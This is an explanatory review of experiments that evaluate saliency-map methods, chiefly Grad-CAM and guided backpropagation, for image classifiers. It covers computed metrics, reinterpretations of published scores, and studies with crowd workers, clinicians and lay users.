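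### Is a high sparseness score good or bad?

The sparseness result looks wrong because Kares and colleagues rate Grad-CAM as more concise than guided backpropagation, even though Grad-CAM covers the picture with a smooth patch and guided backpropagation leaves most of it blank. They describe sparseness as the number of non-zero values in a map, so a low score means a concise map. They computed it with Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations.

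Another common measure of sparseness runs the other way. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which tests saliency maps for vehicle AI, uses the Gini index, a formula that economists also use for inequality of income. With the d values of a map sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = 1 − 2 × sum over k of (kth value ÷ total) × (d − k + 0.5) ÷ d

The index is 0 if every pixel has the same value and close to 1 if a single pixel out of many has all of it. A high score therefore means a sparse map. Three maps of four pixels show how the measures compare:

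| Map | Non-zero values | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

As a map gets more concentrated, the count and the entropy fall while the Gini index rises.

The published numbers suggest which measure the researchers really used. Entropy is

H = −sum over pixels of p × ln(p)

where p is each pixel's share of the map's total. A map spread evenly over m pixels has entropy ln(m), and no map with m non-zero pixels can exceed that. Grad-CAM's average entropy of 10.49 therefore requires at least 36,000 non-zero pixels on average, or 72% of a 224 × 224 photograph. If the sparseness score of 0.428 were the share of non-zero pixels, only 43% would be non-zero, which is impossible. This calculation assumes the usual input size for ResNet-50 and natural logarithms, but both are standard.

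The Gini index has no such conflict. It would make guided backpropagation the most concentrated, then LIME, then Grad-CAM, which matches both the entropy ranking and the look of the maps. So the paper's reading of the sparseness scores is very probably backwards, which would mean that guided backpropagation leads on five metrics instead of four, and Grad-CAM only on insertion. Checking the Quantus code that the team ran would confirm or refute this.

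The five-to-one lead overstates guided backpropagation's advantage, because two of the metrics it won, entropy and sparseness, both measure nearly the same thing, how concentrated a map is. A concentrated map isn't necessarily right, since one with a single bright pixel in a random place would score almost perfectly on both.

### Do the scores predict how well people do?

If a computed metric could replace participants, researchers could skip the expensive experiment. Kares and colleagues tested this by checking, within each group, whether people's accuracy estimates were better for classes whose maps scored well. The table shows how many percentage points people's error changes when a metric rises by 1. An asterisk marks p-values below .05.

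| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54* |
| Deletion | 2.36 | 43.43* | 24.32* |
| Monotonicity | −5.53 | 32.37* | −0.86 |
| Average sensitivity | −305.60* | −1.63 | −95.04* |
| Energy pointing game | −13.80* | −17.78* | −5.38 |
| Entropy | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| Sparseness | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |

An increase of 1 is unrealistically large for most of these metrics, so smaller steps are easier to interpret. With guided backpropagation, if a class's maps had 10 percentage points more of their total saliency inside the box, estimates for that class tended to be about 1.8 points closer to the truth. If the deletion score was worse by 0.1, estimates tended to be about 4.3 points further off.

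According to the paper, five of the twelve significant results point in the expected direction and seven in the opposite direction. The paper concludes that the metrics can't replace user studies, and that developers may have to choose between concise maps and maps that people understand.

With sparseness reversed, its two significant results mean that people did better with more concentrated maps, as expected, and the count becomes seven to five. For guided backpropagation, concentrated maps are then associated with better estimates on both entropy and sparseness. For Grad-CAM, people still seem to have done better with more spread-out heatmaps, as measured by entropy. That could be because a broader patch covers more of the animal, or it could be an accident of the twelve classes.

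The analysis too easily makes such accidents look statistically significant. Everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each metric has only twelve values per group, one for each class. The statistical model accounts for differences in skill between people, but not for differences in difficulty between classes. Suppose the classifier does unusually badly on one class, and nearly everyone overestimates its performance there by 40 points. Any metric that happens to be high for that class will seem to harm people's estimates, and because about 50 people made the same mistake, the result will look highly significant.

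With twelve independent classes, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the .05 level. If we wrongly treat all 600 ratings (50 people times twelve classes) as independent, 0.08 is enough. Some of the correlations marked with asterisks would probably not be significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between classes.

Localisation seems the most promising of the seven because it predicted better estimates in two groups, and the trend in the third was in the same direction. But participants had learned to trust the classifier when the important areas fell on the animal. Maps with most of their value inside the box would therefore lead them to give high estimates, which would be close to the truth for any class the classifier handled well. If a classifier relied on the background and still got most photographs right, the same rule would make people's estimates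 worse.

Kares and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM when people's understanding matters most. They suggest that guided backpropagation may suit safety-critical uses and regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence on that inconclusive. This second suggestion is hard to defend because none of the seven metrics measures whether a map changes with the class, and in other tests guided backpropagation's maps hardly did. An auditor who wants to know why a classifier labelled a scan "tumour" instead of "healthy" would get nearly the same map for both labels.

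## Other experiments with people: crowds, clinicians and comparisons with no map

Two other research teams have shown people both kinds of map, with opposite results. About 3,200 crowd workers did better with Grad-CAM than with guided backpropagation, but six neurosurgeons gave guided backpropagation one of the highest ratings among 16 methods and Grad-CAM the lowest. Some larger experiments left out guided backpropagation but included a group that saw no map. Because Kares and colleagues had no such group, the larger experiments are better evidence on whether Grad-CAM helps people at all.

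### Guessing a photograph from its most salient pixels

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, adapted a game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other tries to name the object as early as possible. In their version, a saliency map determined which parts to uncover. Workers, who never saw the map itself, first saw only the 5% of the photograph's pixels that it ranked highest. They chose from a list with the correct label, several wrong ones and "I don't know". If they didn't choose the correct label, they were shown more of the photograph, first 10%, then 15%, 30% and beyond.

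The maps came from a ResNet-50, applied to 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals. Ten workers judged each photograph with each method. Lu and colleagues plotted the share of correct answers against the share of pixels shown and measured the area under the curve, so a higher score means people recognised the object with fewer pixels shown.

| Order in which pixels appeared | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
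| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 |

If people who have answered correctly count as correct at every later step, the score is roughly one minus the average share of the photograph they needed to see. That share is about 36% with Grad-CAM and 53% with guided backpropagation for food, and about 25% and 30% for animals. The ranking of these two methods didn't change when Lu and colleagues recalculated the scores with far fewer workers, so it is unlikely to depend on a few unusual people.

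Grad-CAM's lead probably comes mostly from the shape of its map. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, 5% of the pixels would fill a square about 50 pixels wide. Grad-CAM's heatmap is smooth, so its top pixels form one or two connected pieces of the photograph, such as most of a cat's face. Guided backpropagation spreads the same number of pixels along thin lines all over the cat, so the worker sees specks of fur with gaps between them. Lu and colleagues also attribute the lead to the connected regions. They find the result rather counter-intuitive, because guided backpropagation traces the outlines of objects more accurately.

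The gap between the two methods was 0.17 for food but only 0.06 for animals. This may be because people can often recognise an animal from parts of its outline, whereas a bowl of soup has no distinctive outline, so they need to see its colour and texture. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Workers can do this task without learning anything about the network. For the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map would uncover the snow first, and workers would have to wait to see the animal. They would do better with a map that wrongly highlighted the animal's face. Each animal photograph also contained only one kind of animal, so outlining everything did not put guided backpropagation at a disadvantage.

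Lu and colleagues also ran automated tests on the same photographs. When they kept only the top-ranked pixels and had the network classify what was left, Grad-CAM scored 0.669 on food and guided backpropagation 0.340. When they removed the top-ranked pixels, where a lower score is better, guided backpropagation scored 0.060 and Grad-CAM 0.159. Removing random pixels scored 0.140, slightly better than Grad-CAM. In the 2025 comparison, Grad-CAM likewise did better on insertion and guided backpropagation on deletion. Keeping the top pixels is nearly the task the workers had, so we would expect that test to agree best with their results, and it did.

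### Ratings by clinicians

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, asked six neurosurgeons (five residents and a fellow) to rate how closely the areas highlighted in heatmaps matched their clinical judgment. The heatmaps explained a network that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from four kinds of MRI scan of the same patient, each of which brings out different tissue. The table shows four of the 16 heatmap methods.

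| Method | Doctors' rating, 0 to 1 | Share of heat inside the tumour | Score on artificial scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

SmoothGrad had the highest rating and Grad-CAM the lowest. Guided backpropagation tied for second with the plain gradient, an occlusion test and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image.

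This study avoids the main problem with the 2025 comparison, because Jin and colleagues displayed every method the same way. They smoothed each map, coloured it red and showed it both alone and over the scan. The doctors therefore can't have preferred guided backpropagation for its usual sharp, grey appearance.

Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage in this task. The network merges the four scans in its first layer, while Grad-CAM works at a late layer, so it produces a single heatmap for all four, which Jin and colleagues copied onto each scan. The doctors wanted to see which scan had mattered, and one said that 90% of the time spent reading such images goes to the contrast-enhanced scan.

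The coarse grid may partly explain why only 2% of the heatmap's heat fell inside the tumour, because it spreads a larger share of the heat outside the tumour in three dimensions than in two. If a patch is twice as wide as the tumour in every direction, a quarter of its heat falls on the tumour in a flat picture, but only an eighth in a volume. Copying the heatmap doesn't explain the low figure, since the share is the same on every copy.

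The last column of the table is closer to a test of faithfulness. Jin and colleagues generated artificial scans and trained a second network on them. When the tumour's shape in two of the scans indicated different grades, this network's prediction matched the contrast-enhanced scan 99% of the time. The researchers then measured how much of each map's heat in that scan fell on the tumour. Guided backpropagation had the highest score of the 16 methods and Grad-CAM the lowest. This is good evidence for guided backpropagation on images of this kind, but the test didn't check whether the maps for the two grades differed.

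The ratings are less reliable. They came from the scans of two patients, one whose tumour the network graded correctly and one whose tumour it got wrong, and the doctors hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The order of the better-rated methods therefore means little. Grad-CAM's last place is more reliable, because its average rating rounds to 0.0, which is only possible if nearly all its ratings were close to zero.

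The doctors' ratings also matched the other columns poorly. Guided Grad-CAM put slightly more of its heat in the tumour than guided backpropagation did, yet the doctors rated it 0.1. SmoothGrad, their favourite, did almost as badly as Grad-CAM on the artificial scans. This matters because Jin and colleagues observed that the doctors tended to assume a heatmap faithfully showed how the network had decided. They then accepted or rejected the network's answer according to whether the highlighted areas looked sensible. This works only if sensible-looking maps go with correct answers, and none of the 16 methods met that condition well enough to be useful.

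Guided backpropagation also did well with eye specialists. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) had 14 clinicians rate 13 methods from 0 to 5 on 60 scans of the retina. Guided backpropagation came second with a median of 3.29. Deep Taylor, which uses a mathematical approximation at each unit to divide the network's output among its inputs, came first with 3.85. The plain gradient got 2.44 and the deconvnet 2.32. The study did not include Grad-CAM, so it provides no comparison between Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

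The scans were cross-sections of the retina, where disease often appears as bumps, deposits and pockets of fluid. These have visible boundaries, so a method that draws edges will mark them whether or not the network used them. The clinicians noticed that nearly all the methods mainly detected boundaries, and Singh and colleagues warn that guided backpropagation acts as an edge detector. Guided backpropagation's rating is therefore evidence only that its maps marked things an eye specialist cares about.

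The methods can rank differently when their maps are compared with specialists' markings. Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification*, describe an experiment by Souza and colleagues on early cancer of the oesophagus. Plain saliency maps matched the experts' annotations better than guided backpropagation and three other methods. The experiment didn't include Grad-CAM either.

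A saliency method can rank first in a comparison and still be of little use to doctors. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists commented on five saliency maps for a muscle disease. Most called the maps "not useful" or "not particularly useful", and they complained about misplaced highlights and confusing colour scales.

Researchers can also favour attractive maps before the rating starts. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, 21 specialists rated three methods, and Grad-CAM++ came second to the study's own new method. One ophthalmologist and one AI specialist had picked these three from a longer list for their visual quality and anatomical plausibility. A method whose maps were faithful but untidy had little chance of being selected. The study does say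 its ratings reflect clinical plausibility and not how well the maps explain the model.

None of these ratings shows whether a map helps doctors make better diagnoses. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) is better suited to that question. Three radiologists judged whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, first with only the model's prediction and then again with a saliency map. The maps came from Grad-CAM or from a method for vision transformers. The researchers also mixed in ten random maps and ten that marked the true location, to check whether the random maps would change the radiologists' minds as easily as the correct ones. Three readers are too few to detect a small benefit, but the same design would work with thirty.

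### Learning to predict a network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps help people learn how a network behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw a saliency map with each image they studied. Nobody saw maps while predicting, so the maps could help only if participants had learned something from them that applied to new images.

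The study had three tasks, with about 240 people in each and about 30 per condition. In one, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by relying on the background. In another, it distinguished two families of leaves by features that most people don't know. In the last, it classified foxes as kit foxes or red foxes and got half of the chosen photographs wrong. The study tested six kinds of map, including Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but not guided backpropagation.

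The main measure, called utility, is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with maps ÷ accuracy after training without maps

The accuracies below are averages over the three rounds.

| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | Utility of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.90 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM was the best of the six methods, and its advantage over no map was far too large to be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that Grad-CAM can help people learn something true about a network. Colin and colleagues also gave one group a map of whatever naturally catches the eye, made without using the network. That group did slightly worse than people with no map, so the benefit of Grad-CAM didn't come from just having something extra to look at.

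Its gain on the leaves was not statistically significant. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best there, each with a utility of 1.13, and their gains were significant. On the foxes, none of the six methods beat having no map.

Colin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing which part of an image a network uses from which feature it uses there. If the network relies on snow, a coarse patch over the background shows people nearly everything they need. If it separates two foxes by the shape of their ears, a patch over the ears leaves out the shape. To check this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The maps helped less when these regions were more alike, and the foxes' regions were the most alike. But with only three tasks, anything else that made the foxes harder would produce the same pattern.

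Guided backpropagation would probably have helped people most on the leaf task, because veins and leaf margins are edges and the sharper maps did well there.

### Accepting or rejecting a network's answer

Users more often have to decide whether to accept a network's answer than to predict what it will be. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, gave this task to 320 lay people. Participants saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had chosen and the network's confidence, and said whether the label was right. Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three typical photographs of that class.

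One group got no further help. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in the class as high as possible
- a map of the most prominent object, from a separate program that doesn't consult the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the new one

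| Extra help | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM users did almost exactly as well as people without a map. People who saw the prominent-object map also did about as well, although that map contains no information about the classifier. People who saw similar photographs did significantly better than Grad-CAM users.

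On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs were significantly less accurate than people given no extra help. Grad-CAM users were only about one point less accurate, which could easily be chance. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that visual explanations hurt accuracy here, but their results support this only for the perturbation maps and the photographs. Grad-CAM made no detectable difference on either set of images.

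These accuracies depend heavily on the choice of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues used three kinds in equal numbers: those the network had labelled correctly, those it had labelled wrongly, and those altered slightly to make it label them wrongly. Only a third of the labels were therefore right, and someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group managed on the dogs.

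In ordinary use, most labels are right, and this can reverse the apparent effect of a map. Suppose that a heatmap makes people a little more willing to accept whatever the network answers:

| | No map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy if 75% of labels are right | 80% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy if a third of labels are right | 63% | 62% |

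With these made-up numbers, the map seems to help in one experiment and to hurt slightly in the other, though people behave identically in both.

Something like this probably happened. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the ImageNet results without the altered photographs, giving each kind of photograph the weight it has in practice. Accuracy was then 84.79% with no extra help and as high as 88.77% with a heatmap. With most kinds of explanation, people also accepted more labels. But acceptance can't account for the whole gain, because people with the prominent-object map rejected labels more often than the others and were still more accurate than the group without a map. Perhaps any map that directs attention to the object helps people check the label, in which case the classifier's own evidence may contribute little.

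The same recalculation also changes the result for dogs. A rule that accepted the label whenever the network's confidence was at least 50% was right 81.14% of the time. People did worse than this rule when they had only the confidence score, or the score and a heatmap. With similar photographs, they reached 82.88%, so the harm from similar photographs in the first table doesn't carry over to ordinary pictures of dogs.

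Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.67%. They call this a significant advantage, but if each expert counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in Grad-CAM's favour to about 19 in favour of the photographs. The result agrees with the lay people's result but adds little to it. No experts worked without an explanation, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM helped them.

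### Noticing wrong predictions

In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers had to detect a network's mistakes from its explanations. The workers saw no class names, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Fifty people took part in each version of the experiment. There were two sets of photographs, one showing 200 bird species and the other from ImageNet.

In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw heatmaps for four possible classes and picked both the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the network had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the second task.

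| What workers did with Grad-CAM | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

On the birds, workers believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, their judgments would have been correct only 52.6% of the time. They did somewhat better on ImageNet, at 57.8%.

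Grad-CAM looks better in the four-heatmap task. When the network was wrong about a bird, workers identified the network's choice in 53.6% of cases, about twice the rate expected from guessing. They learned something about the network from the heatmaps, but couldn't learn which class was correct, which is a lot to expect from a heatmap. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer shows the evidence for that answer, so a person needs some knowledge of birds to see the mistake.

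These results seem to conflict with the fox experiment, since bird species also look alike, but workers didn't need to know which feature separated two species. They could choose the heatmap that lined up best with the bird, which would often be the one for the network's preferred class. Colin and colleagues took the maps away before testing people, so their participants couldn't use that shortcut.

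Kim and colleagues also showed workers the correct class name for each ImageNet photograph. When the network was right, the share of correct picks with Grad-CAM fell from 51.2% to 49.2%, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that workers who saw the name tended to look for the heatmap that best covered the named object, which isn't necessarily the one for the class the network chose.

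*HIVE* has no group without a map. Kim and colleagues point out that such a group would have had no basis for an answer, because the class names were hidden, so they compared the results with guessing. The experiment therefore can't show whether a heatmap helps someone who already sees the label and the network's confidence. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague ideas on a fine-grained numerical scale. That objection applies mainly to other explanations in the study, which match parts of an image to stored examples, and much less to a choice between four heatmaps.

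People still liked having explanations. Across the four methods in *HIVE*, including Grad-CAM, participants would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. They rated their understanding of the method lower after seeing their own scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

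### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Grad-CAM does best when knowing the right region is enough, as when a worker must name an object from a small piece of it or discover that a network relies on snow. The neurosurgeons needed to know which of four scans mattered and where the tumour was, and a single coarse heatmap was badly suited to both. Guided backpropagation got good ratings from clinicians looking at tumours and retinal damage, where outlines are informative and there was usually no second object to cause confusion.

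How impressive a result looks depends on the baseline. Grad-CAM easily beat randomly chosen pixels in the guessing game, but that only shows it finds objects. On the mixed set of ImageNet photographs, it made almost no difference compared with giving people just the label and the network's confidence. A study that compares saliency maps only with one another will always rank one first, even if people would have done just as well without a map.

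Participants' prior knowledge also matters. Most people can recognise a teapot, so they can use a map to check that the network has used the teapot. Few can tell one mountain dog from another, and a red patch over the dog's head doesn't show them how. Doctors know what the scan should show, so they may judge the map by whether it matches their own reading. Machine learning experts understand how a heatmap is made, but the five who used Grad-CAM still got nearly a third of their answers wrong.

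Earlier experiments are hard to use in this comparison because they tested other maps or showed several together. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) tested whether maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand a CNN's decisions. Shen and Huang (2020) showed people Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation and SmoothGrad maps together and asked them to work out which wrong label the network had given, so Grad-CAM's effect can't be separated from that of the other two maps. Neither study included guided backpropagation.

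Computed scores don't resolve the disagreement. In the 2025 comparison, people seemed to do better when more of a map fell on the object. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak correlation of this kind for Grad-CAM on ImageNet (0.15 to 0.22) and practically none on dogs. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a heatmap covered the object and how much people believed the prediction. The rule the 2025 participants had learned for judging the classifier may explain the difference. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

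Adding guided backpropagation to these experiments would cost very little. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one more method costs about $50 per task, and Kim and colleagues paid $70 for 50 people to do the four-heatmap task with Grad-CAM. Both teams have released their materials. The four-heatmap task would be especially informative because guided backpropagation tends to give nearly the same map for every class. If it does so there, workers should do no better than guessing.
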